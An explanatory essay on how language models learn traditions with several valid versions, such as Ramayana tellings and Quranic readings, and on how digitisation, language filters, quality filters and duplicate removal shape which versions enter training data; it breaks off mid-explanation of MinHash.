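# How language models represent traditions that have several valid versions

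## Traditions with several valid versions, and how a language model learns from text

Many religious, legal and literary traditions contain more than one version of a text, story, ruling or practice. Members of some traditions accept several versions as valid, while members of others have argued for centuries over which is right. A tradition of either kind is a plural tradition, and a version is any one of its texts, tellings, readings or rulings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and answer questions about these traditions. Their answers, usually a few paragraphs long, can name several versions or present one as though it were the whole tradition.

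The story of Rama, told across South and Southeast Asia, contains a small but famous example. Rama is a prince living in forest exile with his wife Sita and his brother Lakshmana. The demon king Ravana, who wants Sita, has another demon take the shape of a golden deer and lure the brothers away. In the version most people remember, Lakshmana draws a line around the hut before he leaves and tells Sita not to cross it. Ravana then arrives disguised as a holy man, coaxes her over the line and carries her off. "Lakshmana's line" is now a common Indian expression for a limit that nobody should overstep.

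In the Sanskrit *Ramayana* of Valmiki, the earliest extensive literary treatment of the story, Lakshmana does not draw a line around the hut. In Richman's synopsis of Valmiki for newcomers, in *Many Ramayanas* (1991), Ravana simply gains entrance to the dwelling once the brothers have left. Scholars usually credit the *Ranganatha Ramayanamu*, a Telugu poem of about the thirteenth or fourteenth century, with first putting the line into writing. Tulsidas, whose sixteenth-century Hindi telling is the one that much of north India knows best, leaves it out of the abduction scene and has Ravana's wife mention it in passing much later. Whether Lakshmana drew the line therefore depends on the version, and an unqualified yes or no is wrong about at least one of them.

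### Ramanujan's "tellings"

The poet and translator A. K. Ramanujan gave the best-known account of this plurality in *Three Hundred Ramayanas*, an essay published in Richman's collection. Delhi University dropped the essay from a history syllabus in 2011. The number in the title comes from Camille Bulcke, who counted three hundred tellings in 1950. Ramanujan lists twenty-two Asian languages in which the story is told and twenty-five or more tellings in Sanskrit alone. He also includes plays, puppet theatre and temple reliefs.

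He prefers "tellings" to "versions" or "variants" because the usual words "can and typically do imply that there is an invariant", an original from which the rest depart, and people usually take Valmiki's poem to be that original. His objection is partly historical. What travelled from one language to the next was often some other poet's work. The eighteenth-century Thai *Ramakien* owes much to the Tamil poem of Kampan, and many of its characters have Tamil names where one would expect Sanskrit ones. (For law and scripture as well as story, "version" remains the handier word, and it need not imply an original.)

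He supports the rest of his case by comparing tellings closely, above all two tellings of the story of Ahalya. The god Indra comes to Ahalya, the wife of the sage Gautama, in her husband's shape. In Valmiki's telling, she recognises Indra and agrees anyway, out of curiosity. Gautama catches him leaving and curses them both. Indra loses his testicles, which the gods later replace with a ram's, and Ahalya must stay at the hermitage for thousands of years, invisible, feeding on air and rolling in ash, until Rama comes. In Kampan's twelfth-century poem, she realises during the act what is happening and cannot bring herself to stop. Indra tries to slip away as a cat. Gautama covers him with a thousand vaginas, which later become eyes, and turns Ahalya to stone. The dust of Rama's feet brings her back to life.

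Ramanujan says the episode is essentially the same in both poems but its texture is very different. Valmiki's Rama is a god-man who has to live within human limits. Kampan was influenced by bhakti, the devotional religion of the Tamil saints, and his Rama is clearly a god, so Ahalya's release from stone becomes the pattern for the release of every soul. Anyone who says that Ahalya turned to stone is knowingly or unknowingly following Kampan or the southern folklore he drew on.

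Other tellings contradict one another outright. Vimalasuri, a Jain poet, set out to correct what Jains regarded as Hindu slander of Ravana. His Ravana is a learned and noble man ruined by a single passion. Lakshmana kills him, not Rama, because Rama is a Jain soul in his last birth and will not kill anything. In a Kannada song cycle performed by an Untouchable bard, Sita is Ravana's daughter. Ravana eats a magic mango that he should have shared with his wife, becomes pregnant, and sneezes Sita out. In Kannada, *sita* means "he sneezed".

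Ramanujan borrows three terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce to describe how such different works are related. A retelling is iconic where it keeps the structure of its predecessor, as Kampan mostly keeps Valmiki's order of events. It is indexical where it fills that structure with local detail, as when the Bengali Rama has a Bengali wedding with Bengali food. It is symbolic where it uses the same names and plot to say something new, even the opposite, as Vimalasuri does. Every retelling mixes the three, including modern scholarly translations. Each author draws on what Ramanujan calls a pool of signifiers, a common stock of characters, incidents, names and places. On this account, a summary that keeps only the shared plot preserves what is iconic but loses what is local or contrary, which is most of what each community values in its own tellings.

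Valmiki's poem has a good claim to special status because it is very old and enormously influential, and Richman acknowledges that many later authors refer to it as an authority. Ramanujan's favourite example also depends on earlier tellings. In several later poems, Rama tries to leave Sita behind, and she retorts that in all the countless *Ramayanas* before this one she has always gone with him. Ramanujan also withdraws, as too extreme, his suggestion that the tellings share only a name, and proposes instead that they form families, one around Valmiki and another around Vimalasuri. But he rejects the habit of grading every other telling by its distance from Valmiki. Literary history cannot settle whether a devotee ought to give Valmiki greater religious authority.

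### Kinds of plurality

Traditions can vary in ways other than rival retellings, and what counts as a correct answer depends on the kind of variation. The narrowest kind is variant readings within a single text. Muslims recite the Quran in several accepted ways, and in the opening chapter God is called the owner of the Day of Judgement in one recitation and its king in another. Lists of sacred books vary on a larger scale. Protestant Bibles usually have 66 books and Catholic Bibles 73, while the Ethiopian Orthodox Church traditionally counts 81. Each church holds its own list to be the right one, so the number of books in the Bible has a definite answer once the church is specified.

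Jurists from different legal schools can disagree on a rule and still recognise each other's schools as legitimate. In Islamic law, for example, the Shafi'i school requires a man to wash again before prayer if he touches his wife's bare skin, and the Hanafi school does not. A Hanafi who wants to know what to do needs the Hanafi ruling, but a student who wants to know what Islamic law requires needs to learn both rulings and that the disagreement is itself an accepted part of the law.

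Some traditions have no fixed text for a version to depart from. Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales* (1960) draws on recordings that he and his teacher Milman Parry made of epic singers in Yugoslavia. The singers composed each song as they performed, rather than memorising it, from a stock of formulas (phrases that fit the metre) and themes (such as the arming of a hero or the gathering of an army). Some insisted that they repeated a song word for word, but the recordings showed that they did not. One singer, Avdo Međedović, listened to a song that was new to him and then sang it at nearly three times the length. Lord concluded that every performance is an original, and that people look for one true text of such a song because they are used to print. Once a transcript of one performance is in a library or a dataset, though, it looks the same as a fixed text.

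Some knowledge belongs to only part of a community. In many Aboriginal Australian communities, certain ceremonial stories are for initiated men and others are for women, while outsiders hear an open version that leaves much out. It may therefore be wrong to give an outsider the most complete answer.

A tradition can have several versions without everyone in it accepting them all. In the Ramayana told by the Santals, a people with a large oral literature, both Ravana and Lakshmana seduce Sita. Ramanujan says this horrifies any Hindu brought up on Valmiki or Kampan. An answer would misdescribe the tradition if it left out the Santal telling or presented it as one that everyone accepts.

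### Frequency and prestige

One version can crowd out the rest because people repeat it most or because they respect it most. In the Rama story, the most repeated version and the most respected one differ. Richman describes Valmiki's poem as for centuries the most prestigious *Ramayana* in many Indian circles, and also the one that Western scholars have studied most. The story as people commonly tell it includes a line drawn around the hut and Ahalya turning to stone, neither of which is in Valmiki's poem.

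In January 1987, Doordarshan, India's state broadcaster, began a weekly *Ramayana* serial in Hindi. Observers estimated the audience at over eighty million. Many viewers bathed before watching and hung garlands on the television set. The historian Romila Thapar feared that the serial would become the accepted version for the whole country and that other tellings would disappear, since no earlier performance had reached so many people at once or seemed so authoritative. Richman and her contributors disagreed and saw the serial as one more telling in a tradition that remains open to new ones.

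The serial was due to end before the events of the seventh book, in which Rama banishes the pregnant Sita. Sanitation workers in Jalandhar went on strike over the omission, the strike spread to other cities in north India, and the government paid for the extra episodes. Philologists have long argued that the seventh book is a late addition to Valmiki's poem, so a scholar looking for the most authentic text might well leave out the events the strikers wanted included.

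A telling can be well known among listeners but rare in writing. A whole district may know a song that exists in only one printed transcription, and for the Kannada song cycle Ramanujan relied on a single transcription from 1973. Valmiki's telling has editions, translations, commentaries and classroom summaries in many languages. Richman's book shows how the imbalance grows. She rejects the idea that Valmiki's is the original *Ramayana*, but she summarises it for readers new to the story because it is the telling that most Western scholars know and that her contributors take for granted. Her choice is sensible, but it adds another summary of Valmiki to the written record from which language models learn.

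### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books and other text to predict each token (roughly a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For every token, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average penalty. Suppose a passage reads "Gautama cursed his wife, and she turned to", and the next word is "stone". If the model gave "stone" a probability of 0.5, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Over many passages with the same opening, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each next word appears in those passages.

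In this procedure, only the surrounding words can identify a passage as Valmiki's or Kampan's. A model can learn both tellings and keep them separate when a question names one. When the question names neither, the version the model gives is its default answer.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet a useful chatbot. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers. They also have human raters or other models score its attempts, then adjust it towards the kind of answer that scores well. The model picks up the graders' preferences about length and confidence, and it can also pick up their beliefs about the subject. For example, a grader who thinks of Valmiki's poem as the real *Ramayana* may mark down an answer that opens with Kampan.

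Many chatbots add retrieval, in which a search system looks up documents and gives the model passages from them along with the user's question. The model bases its answer on these passages, but its internal numbers don't change. The answer depends heavily on which documents the search ranks first, so a model trained on five versions of a story may report only the version in the passages it receives.

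### Religious questions put to ChatGPT

People already ask chatbots a very large number of such questions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, analysed requests from September 2025 to September 2026 and released its estimates in October 2026. The Christian Post reported in *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week. About 45% of them (more than 31 million) concern Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% (nearly 3 million) Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism.

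About 22 million of the weekly requests are for help studying religious texts. Another 16 million concern practices and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity concern Bible passages. The shares describe what people ask about, which may not be their own religion. Christian Today, in *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, raised the possibility that some users are learning about other faiths. But requests about Islam rise around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rise around Easter, which suggests that many come from people who observe those days.

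Explaining a passage of scripture involves choosing a translation and a line of commentary. OpenAI's researchers wrote that people ask ChatGPT to find commentaries by scholars within their own tradition and to explain how that tradition approaches a question, and that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". That describes the role OpenAI wants for ChatGPT, but its answers still have to follow one version or another. For example, someone who asks what became of Ahalya without specifying a version of her story will still get a particular version.

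The five religions in the press accounts make up 86% of requests, which leaves roughly ten million a week for everything else. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, an article for the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. A similar question applies to branches within the larger religions. The reported shares cover only whole religions, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 31 million requests about Islam came from Shia Muslims and how many from Sunni Muslims, or how often the person asking stated their branch.

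## Which versions become digital text

A language model can learn a version of a tradition only after somebody has typed, scanned or transcribed it. Scholars, governments, churches and volunteers chose most of the versions to digitize, usually for good reasons of their own and often decades before AI companies began to collect text. The Quran is an unusually well-documented case because Muslim scholars have recorded its accepted variants word by word and its digital copies have a short, traceable history.

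### From ten readings to one digital text

Muslim scholars accept ten readings of the Quran, each named after an early reciter and passed down by two main transmitters. The traditional explanation is that the Prophet Muhammad taught the text in more than one way. Yaqeen Institute's *The Origins of the Variant Readings of the Qur'an* (2019) retells a report in which his companion Umar heard a man named Hisham reciting a chapter in an unfamiliar form and dragged him to the Prophet. Muhammad had each man recite and told both that God had revealed it that way. The early written text had no vowel marks and did not consistently use dots to distinguish similar consonants, so the same string of letters could be read in two ways.

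Quran.com's *A Brief Guide to the Ten Readings (Qira'at)* describes the ten readings as equally authoritative. It also states that there is only one Quran, that the readings agree on most of it, and that learning one of them from a trusted teacher is more than enough. A Muslim who knows one reading therefore has the whole Quran, though not every accepted way of reciting it.

Scholars began to narrow the range of Qur'anic readings a thousand years before computers. In tenth-century Baghdad, Ibn Mujahid surveyed the readings of seven earlier specialists, and later scholars added three more. Melchert (2025), in *Variant Qur’anic Readings Before and After Ibn Mujāhid*, compared Ibn Mujahid's survey with the work of ninth-century grammarians. The grammarians increasingly favoured a defined set of readings but agreed little about whose to include.

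Most Muslims today know the Quran in the reading of Asim, a reciter from Kufa in Iraq, as his student Hafs transmitted it. This version, usually called Hafs, was already widespread when the Egyptian government decided that its state schools needed a uniform text. A committee prepared an edition in Hafs under the supervision of al-Azhar, a major centre of Sunni learning, and it appeared in Cairo in 1924. According to IFAO's *Catalogue des publications*, few people noticed it at the time. Hafs never displaced the reading of Nafi of Medina, the main alternative in North Africa. Muslims in Morocco, Algeria and much of West Africa still use a transmission of Nafi's reading called Warsh, and those in Libya and most of Tunisia use another called Qalun.

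Hafs and Warsh differ mainly in pronunciation, but some differences change the wording. In verse 19:19, an angel tells Mary why he has come. In Hafs he says *li-ahaba*, "that I may give" you a pure son. In Warsh he says *li-yahaba*, "that He may give" you one, where "He" is God. A translator has to choose between "I" and "He", although believers easily reconcile the two readings, since the angel acts on God's orders, and no doctrine depends on the choice.

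Warsh was also harder to put on a computer. Printed Warsh copies keep the old spelling of this word and place a small letter *ya* over it to show the pronunciation. In 2019 that sign was missing from Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number so that different computers can display it. *Arabic additions for Quranic orthographies* (Pournader and Anderson, 2019) lists it among 39 missing characters, most of them for Qurans from Northwest Africa, and notes that it seems to occur only once in the whole Warsh text. According to *Arabic Extended-B*, Unicode 14.0 added 28 of the characters they proposed in a single new block. Work continued in 2024, when Unicode's *Proposal to Encode Sixteen Quranic Arabic Characters* drew examples from copies in Warsh and in the reading of al-Kisa'i.

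Hafs reached digital text much more easily. In *A Computational System to Handle the Orthographic Layer of Tajwīd*, González Martínez (2025) traces the two digital Qurans that use modern Quranic spelling, from the Tanzil project and the Dutch company DecoType, to the Medina Quran that a Saudi state printing complex issued in 1985. The Medina Quran in turn follows the second Cairo edition, of 1952. Philipp Bruckmayr, whom she cites, considers the Medina text a copy of the Cairo one in all but two letters.

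The Tanzil team wanted to produce an accurate digital Quran. Dukes (2013), in *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank*, reports that earlier digital Qurans often contained typing errors, and that in January 2008 Google's top result for one verse had a misspelled word. The team compared existing digital copies, ran automatic checks based on Arabic grammar, and then checked the letters and marks by hand against the Medina edition. This procedure catches misprints very well, but it would also flag a correct Warsh spelling as an error, because its only standard of correctness is the Medina edition, which is a Hafs copy.

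Dukes built the Quranic Arabic Corpus on the Tanzil text. The corpus labels every word of the Quran with its root, part of speech and other grammatical features, and its website had over two million users a year when he wrote. He explains that comparing readings was beyond the scope of his thesis, so "a single copy of the Quran was chosen for annotation". That was a reasonable limit for one doctoral project, but he understates the differences between Hafs and Warsh when he describes them as slight variations in spelling. In 19:19 the subject of the verb changes, so a first-person label that is correct for Hafs is wrong for Warsh.

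Researchers who reuse the data inherit the choice of version. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) describes software that checks transcripts of recitation against the Tanzil text and uses the Quranic Arabic Corpus for grammar. Audio collections can also favour one version. For *Automatic Pronunciation Error Detection and Correction of the Holy Quran's Learners* (2025), researchers gathered 893 hours of Hafs recitation from 22 reciters, 15 of them from Egypt and none from Morocco, Algeria or Tunisia. They accounted for variation within Hafs, such as vowels that a reciter may hold for two, four, five or six beats. A Moroccan child who recites Warsh correctly would still need software with a different standard.

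### The Bible in small languages

Digital copies of the Quran mostly use one reading, though the tradition as a whole is very well recorded. For many small languages, the problem is that one religious book makes up most of the available text. Missionary organisations have translated the Bible into languages with few other books. Developers of translation software also need translations they can match with English text, and the Bible's numbered verses make this easy.

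*The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,009 translations of all or part of the Bible in 833 languages from 75 language families. About a quarter are in languages of Papua New Guinea. Many are incomplete, and translators have usually finished the New Testament first.

To make the verses comparable, the researchers removed footnotes and cross-references and fitted every translation to one system of verse numbers. Both steps help translation software, but they hide signs of disagreement. Translators often use footnotes to note that ancient manuscripts differ or that a phrase could mean something else. Numbering also varies between churches. The psalm that Protestants know as the 23rd is the 22nd in the traditional Greek and Latin numbering.

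The corpus is also weighted towards the shorter Protestant list of books. Åkerman and colleagues kept the extra books of Catholic and Orthodox Bibles, known as the Deuterocanon, where they found them, but excluded them from their analysis because so few translations had them. A developer who relies on the corpus will have no more than the 66 Protestant books for most of its languages, even where many local Christians belong to other churches.

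In some places, missionaries shaped both the written language and its largest text. Tangkhul, a language of northeast India with between 150,000 and 200,000 speakers, had no written form until the missionary William Pettigrew published a primer in 1897. For *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) assembled 38,336 Tangkhul-English sentence pairs, mainly from a Bible translation, with some from stories and conversation. Their best system scored 39.97 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. The test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, so the score mostly measures how well the system translates the Bible, a bias Vashai and Maiti acknowledge.

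More than 90% of people in Guinea-Bissau use Guinea-Bissau Creole, or Kiriol, but nearly all of the language's public digital text is religious. For *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) collected 38,578 Kiriol sentences with Portuguese and English translations. The Bible supplied 29,876 of them and publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses another 7,099. The remaining 1,603 came from the only general source, a bilingual dictionary with example sentences about food, family and work.

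The researchers set aside 1,000 dictionary sentences as a test. Systems trained only on the religious material averaged 4.23 BLEU on them, which is close to useless. Adding just 300 to 600 other dictionary sentences to the training data raised scores by 4.0 to 6.7 points. But a native speaker who rated samples from both kinds of system saw hardly any improvement. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for the difference to show. The added sentences came from the same dictionary as the test, so some of the BLEU gain may reflect a better match to the dictionary's short, simple style.

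These were small translation systems, and a large chatbot can carry over much of what it has learned in other languages, but the shortage of Kiriol text affects both. The available text also misrepresents who speaks the language. Christians are a minority in Guinea-Bissau and Muslims outnumber them, yet a developer looking for religious text in Kiriol will find a Christian Bible, a magazine from one small Christian denomination, and very little by Muslims or followers of local religions. Rowe and colleagues share their dataset only with academic researchers on request, partly to keep it out of large models whose developers have not sought consent.

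### Wikipedia and knowledge without published sources

Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, so its rules on evidence affect what models can learn. Editors may include only what a reader could check in a reliable published source, and they may not add their own research. Recordings can count as sources, but the English Wikipedia requires that a reputable third party produced them and that an archived copy exists. Editors can therefore cite a visiting anthropologist's published description of a village ritual, even if it contains mistakes, but not a grandmother's unpublished account of the same ritual, even if everyone in the village would confirm it.

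Wikipedia has a strong reason to require published sources. Anyone can edit it, usually under a pseudonym, and without such sources other editors could not tell a real custom from an invented one and would struggle to judge whether one speaker's account was typical.

In 2011 the writer and researcher Achal Prabhala tried another approach in the Oral Citations project, with a grant from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. He and local Wikipedia editors in India and South Africa interviewed people in Malayalam, Hindi and Northern Sotho about everyday subjects with little or no published literature, such as village games. They put the recordings online and cited them in articles, much as they would cite a book. A documentary about the project, *People Are Knowledge*, made the case for the method.

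Supporters argued that anyone could listen to the recordings and check the article against them. Critics replied that an editor who picks the speakers, asks the questions and interprets the answers is doing original research. A recording can preserve a version that no book contains, but an article built on one interview may present a single family's or village's version as the custom of a whole region. Several recordings, each labelled with the speaker and place, would be much better evidence.

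The English Wikipedia did not make a general exception to its rules for oral citations, but work on the problem continued. In Namibia, Peter Gallert and colleagues worked with an OvaHerero community to study how elders' knowledge might enter the encyclopaedia. Each language edition sets its own policies, so a smaller edition could be more open to oral sources. But if an article appears only in a smaller edition, most readers will not see it and many training collections will not include it.

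### An epic reduced to one English book

A published source can also hide most of what it records. West African griots, who are hereditary historians and praise singers, still perform an epic about Sunjata, who founded the Mali Empire in the thirteenth century. Many English readers know it from *Sundiata: An Epic of Old Mali*, published in 1965. The Guinean historian Djibril Tamsir Niane listened to a griot named Mamadou Kouyaté and wrote a French prose narrative, which G. D. Pickett then translated into English, so the story changed language twice before it reached those readers.

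Niane's prose reads rather like a short novel. In performance, a griot moves between speech, chant and song, usually with an instrument, and another person may answer his lines aloud. He can lengthen the praises of a family whose descendants are in the audience, or cut an episode that would embarrass them. Each performance differs from the last, as it did with Lord's Yugoslav singers.

In 1974, Gordon Innes published three Gambian performances of the Sundiata epic in Mandinka with an English translation. The three griots choose different episodes and give them different weight. A reader who has only *Sundiata* cannot tell which details every griot would include, which Kouyaté preferred and which come from Niane's editing. A model trained mainly on that book and summaries of it lacks the same information. Still, far fewer people outside West Africa would know the story without Niane's book.

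### Versions that digitisation has made easier to find

Digitisation has also made less common versions easier to consult. Until recently, comparing the readings of a Quranic verse generally required specialist Arabic manuals or a trained teacher. In 2026 Quran.com began offering this comparison free in a new study mode. Wherever the readings diverge, the site lists the ten readers and their transmitters, gives the alternatives in Arabic and Latin letters, and translates them where the wording differs.

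The site's *Qira'at* page for verse 2:184 shows how much this adds. The verse lets people who can hardly manage the Ramadan fast make up for it by feeding the poor. One reading has "a needy person" and others have "needy people". The page explains that every reading sets the same rule, which is to feed one needy person for each day missed. Someone who saw only the two translations might think the readings required different amounts of charity.

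Other institutions have widened access. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that Qatar's ministry of Islamic affairs put an encyclopedia of Quranic readings online in January 2026. Saudi Arabia's King Fahd Glorious Qur'an Printing Complex, which prints the Medina Quran, has released the entire text in the Qalun reading as a Word file, according to its announcement *Launching Unicode Uthmanic Font*. González Martínez calls the Cairo text the only fully and accurately encoded Quran, but her standard is strict enough that she rejects even Tanzil's version because it lacks certain recitation marks. For most purposes, a developer who wants a reading other than Hafs can now find one.

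Rare manuscripts are harder to turn into digital text. The Hill Museum & Manuscript Library in Minnesota has put images of thousands of Ethiopian manuscripts online, many from microfilms that a team in Ethiopia began making in the 1970s. Scholars who once had to travel to Minnesota or to a remote monastery can now read them at home. But a photograph of a handwritten page adds nothing to a collection of text until a person or a program transcribes it.

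A version may be hard to notice even when it is fully digitized. Quran.com's page on verse 2:184 prints the Hafs text at the top and lists Hafs first among the readings because it is the most common. A complete Warsh Quran also matches a Hafs one almost word for word, so software that removes near-identical texts from a training collection could remove the Warsh text as a duplicate.

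## How filtering, duplicate removal and weighting change the mix of versions

A model may never learn from a version of a tradition, even if that version is online. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and run it through a pipeline of programs that sort pages by language, discard low-quality text, remove copies and set how often to repeat the remaining documents. Any of these steps can change the balance between versions, although nobody designs them to do so.

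The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about their data pipelines, so most of the evidence comes from open projects. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, which processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and April 2024, into about 5 billion documents in more than a thousand languages other than English.

Researchers have measured how such pipelines affect dialects, topics and regions. But neither Penedo and colleagues nor the other teams doing relevant work ran several versions of one scripture or story through a pipeline and counted which remained. The effect on a particular tradition therefore has to be inferred from the published rules.

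### Sorting pages by language

The first program gives each page a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. FineWeb2 uses the classifier GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages, while a widely used older classifier has 176. If a classifier has no label for a language, the pipeline either discards pages in that language or labels them as another language. Tulsidas wrote his Rama poem in Awadhi, a close relative of modern Hindi, so a pipeline whose classifier has no Awadhi label would discard the poem or count it as Hindi.

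The pipeline then drops pages with low confidence scores. Penedo and colleagues set each language's cut-off at one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The Arabic cut-off is 0.88, which removes about 5% of pages. The Swahili cut-off is only 0.3 but removes almost 65%, because most pages labelled Swahili have very low scores. Models trained on the filtered Swahili pages did better in tests.

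Mislabelled pages can far outnumber genuine ones in a small language's data. Dagbani, which has around a million speakers, at first seemed to have 2 terabytes of text, but most of it was English and German. The pipeline also checked each page for common Dagbani words, but this check missed the error because its word list included English words. The list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later. With a corrected list, the check removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

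The Bible's dominance of text in small languages carries over into FineWeb2, which covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, and Bible sites account for most of these documents. The Bible sites include those of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints as well as general Bible libraries. The imbalance is partly circular, since the Bible was often the only clean text available for training GlotLID to recognise a language. GlotLID may give a lower score to a Muslim sermon or a description of a local ritual in the same language because its vocabulary is different from the Bible's.

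Filters may also remove pages that print several versions side by side. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on English pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. The language filters gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers allowed for topic and length. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. In some cases the software mistook names of people and places for foreign words, but other pages did mix languages or repeat the same content in translation, as a page does when it sets a Sanskrit verse beside two English translations.

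### Stripping vowel signs

Computers can store the same written word in several ways, and normalisation makes the stored forms match. For Arabic, developers sometimes also strip the small signs above and below the letters that mark short vowels. Most modern Arabic omits them anyway. Scholars who compare manuscripts have a similar reason to remove them. One feature request for software based on *CollateX*, a program that finds differences between texts, is to remove Arabic and Syriac vowel signs because some manuscripts have them and others don't. Otherwise, the software reports the same word as a difference.

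In the Quran, a vowel sign may be the only difference between two accepted readings. In the Hafs reading of verse 2:119, God tells Muhammad *wa-la tus'alu*, "you will not be asked" to answer for the people of hell, while in the Warsh reading he says *wa-la tas'al*, "do not ask" about them. The letters are the same in both, so once a program has stripped the vowel signs, nothing in the phrase identifies the reading. A model can still learn about the difference from a commentary that explains it in words.

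Stripping can also turn one reading into another. In the opening chapter, Hafs has "owner" where Warsh has "king". The two words differ by a long *a*, which Quranic spelling often shows as a small letter above the line. If a program removes that letter from a Hafs text, it leaves the ordinary spelling of "king". In modern Arabic spelling, the long *a* is a full-sized letter, so the same program would leave "owner" intact.

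A developer can avoid this damage by stripping the signs only from a temporary copy used to compare documents. The training text then keeps its vowels, but the pipeline may still treat two readings that differ only in these signs as duplicates.

### Quality filters

A quality filter removes documents that fall below some standard. Some early filters were classifiers trained to distinguish a chosen set of good texts from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the good texts were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

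Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to count as high quality. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The scores did not track how factually reliable a news source was or whether a work had won a literary prize.

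Short length and first-person narration both lowered scores in this study. An elder's short account that begins "my grandmother told it this way" has both features, while an encyclopaedia article about the same story is usually longer and has no first-person narrator. A filter of this kind could therefore remove the account and keep the article, regardless of which better represents local tradition.

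Lucy and colleagues found that quality classifiers largely select pages by topic. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, and one trained on Wikipedia itself favoured research and film. Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. A personal site about a family's religious practice is therefore not at a disadvantage merely because an individual made it.

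In the same study, Lucy and colleagues kept only the tenth of pages that a common classifier scored as most clearly English. That tenth included 32% of the pages by self-described Christians and 31% of those by self-described Catholics. Actual pipelines use much looser cutoffs, so the effect in practice is smaller. But unfamiliar names can lower a page's English score, so a page full of Arabic or Sanskrit terms may score lower than one about church life.

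The broadest test of newer filters concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. They also estimated how much African American Language 12 training collections contained. It made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, an English collection, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a version restricted to educational pages.

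These shares are rough because the software that identified African American Language was trained on tweets, and speakers who checked samples from one collection found features of the dialect in fewer than half. In the comparison of filters, two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using Wikipedia as the standard does not always disadvantage a dialect. Most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than tweets or hip hop lyrics. That is encouraging for transcripts of oral tradition, but Deas and colleagues note that such transcripts are rare online and suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

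Some pipelines also remove documents that contain forbidden words. In C4, an older English collection, this filter reduced the share of African American Language from 0.11% to 0.07%. Such a filter may also remove a frank account of how Gautama punishes Indra for seducing Ahalya, but would keep a children's version in which Indra's body is covered in eyes from the start.

FineWeb2 uses simple rules instead of a quality classifier. A document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, and repeated lines may make up no more than a tenth of its characters. Other rules limit repeated phrases, lines that end without punctuation, and the number of lines relative to words. Penedo and colleagues adjusted many of the limits to each language, often using its Wikipedia as the standard. For the rules on punctuation and line length, they set each limit to exclude a tenth of that Wikipedia's articles.

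Wikipedia articles are prose, so these rules could remove a lot of verse and song. Chapter 55 of the Quran repeats "Which of your Lord's favours will you deny?" in 31 of its 78 verses. On a page that prints one verse per line without verse numbers, the repeated lines make up about a third of the text, more than three times the limit. A line-by-line transcript of a griot's performance, with refrains and little punctuation, could also fail. A prose summary of either would pass easily. The upper word limit matters less, because websites usually publish long scriptures chapter by chapter.

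FineWeb2's filtering raised models' average test scores in all nine languages that Penedo and colleagues used to develop it. But the tests cover skills such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, and the researchers acknowledge that these tests do not measure bias or diversity. Losing a regional version of a story would not lower a score unless a test included a question about it. The researchers also released the collection as it was before filtering, so others can try different rules.

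### How duplicate removal works

The web contains a vast number of copies, and training a model on the same page thousands of times wastes computing power and may cause the model to memorise the page. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, FineWeb2 and many other projects use MinHash, a method that compares wording, not meaning.

The program first cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences, such as "Gautama cursed his wife and", then "cursed his wife and she". The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of different sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so the program makes a short signature for each one. A formula called a hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, which is always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps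 the smallest number from each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The documents' smallest numbers match if both documents contain that sequence, so the probability of a match is *s*.

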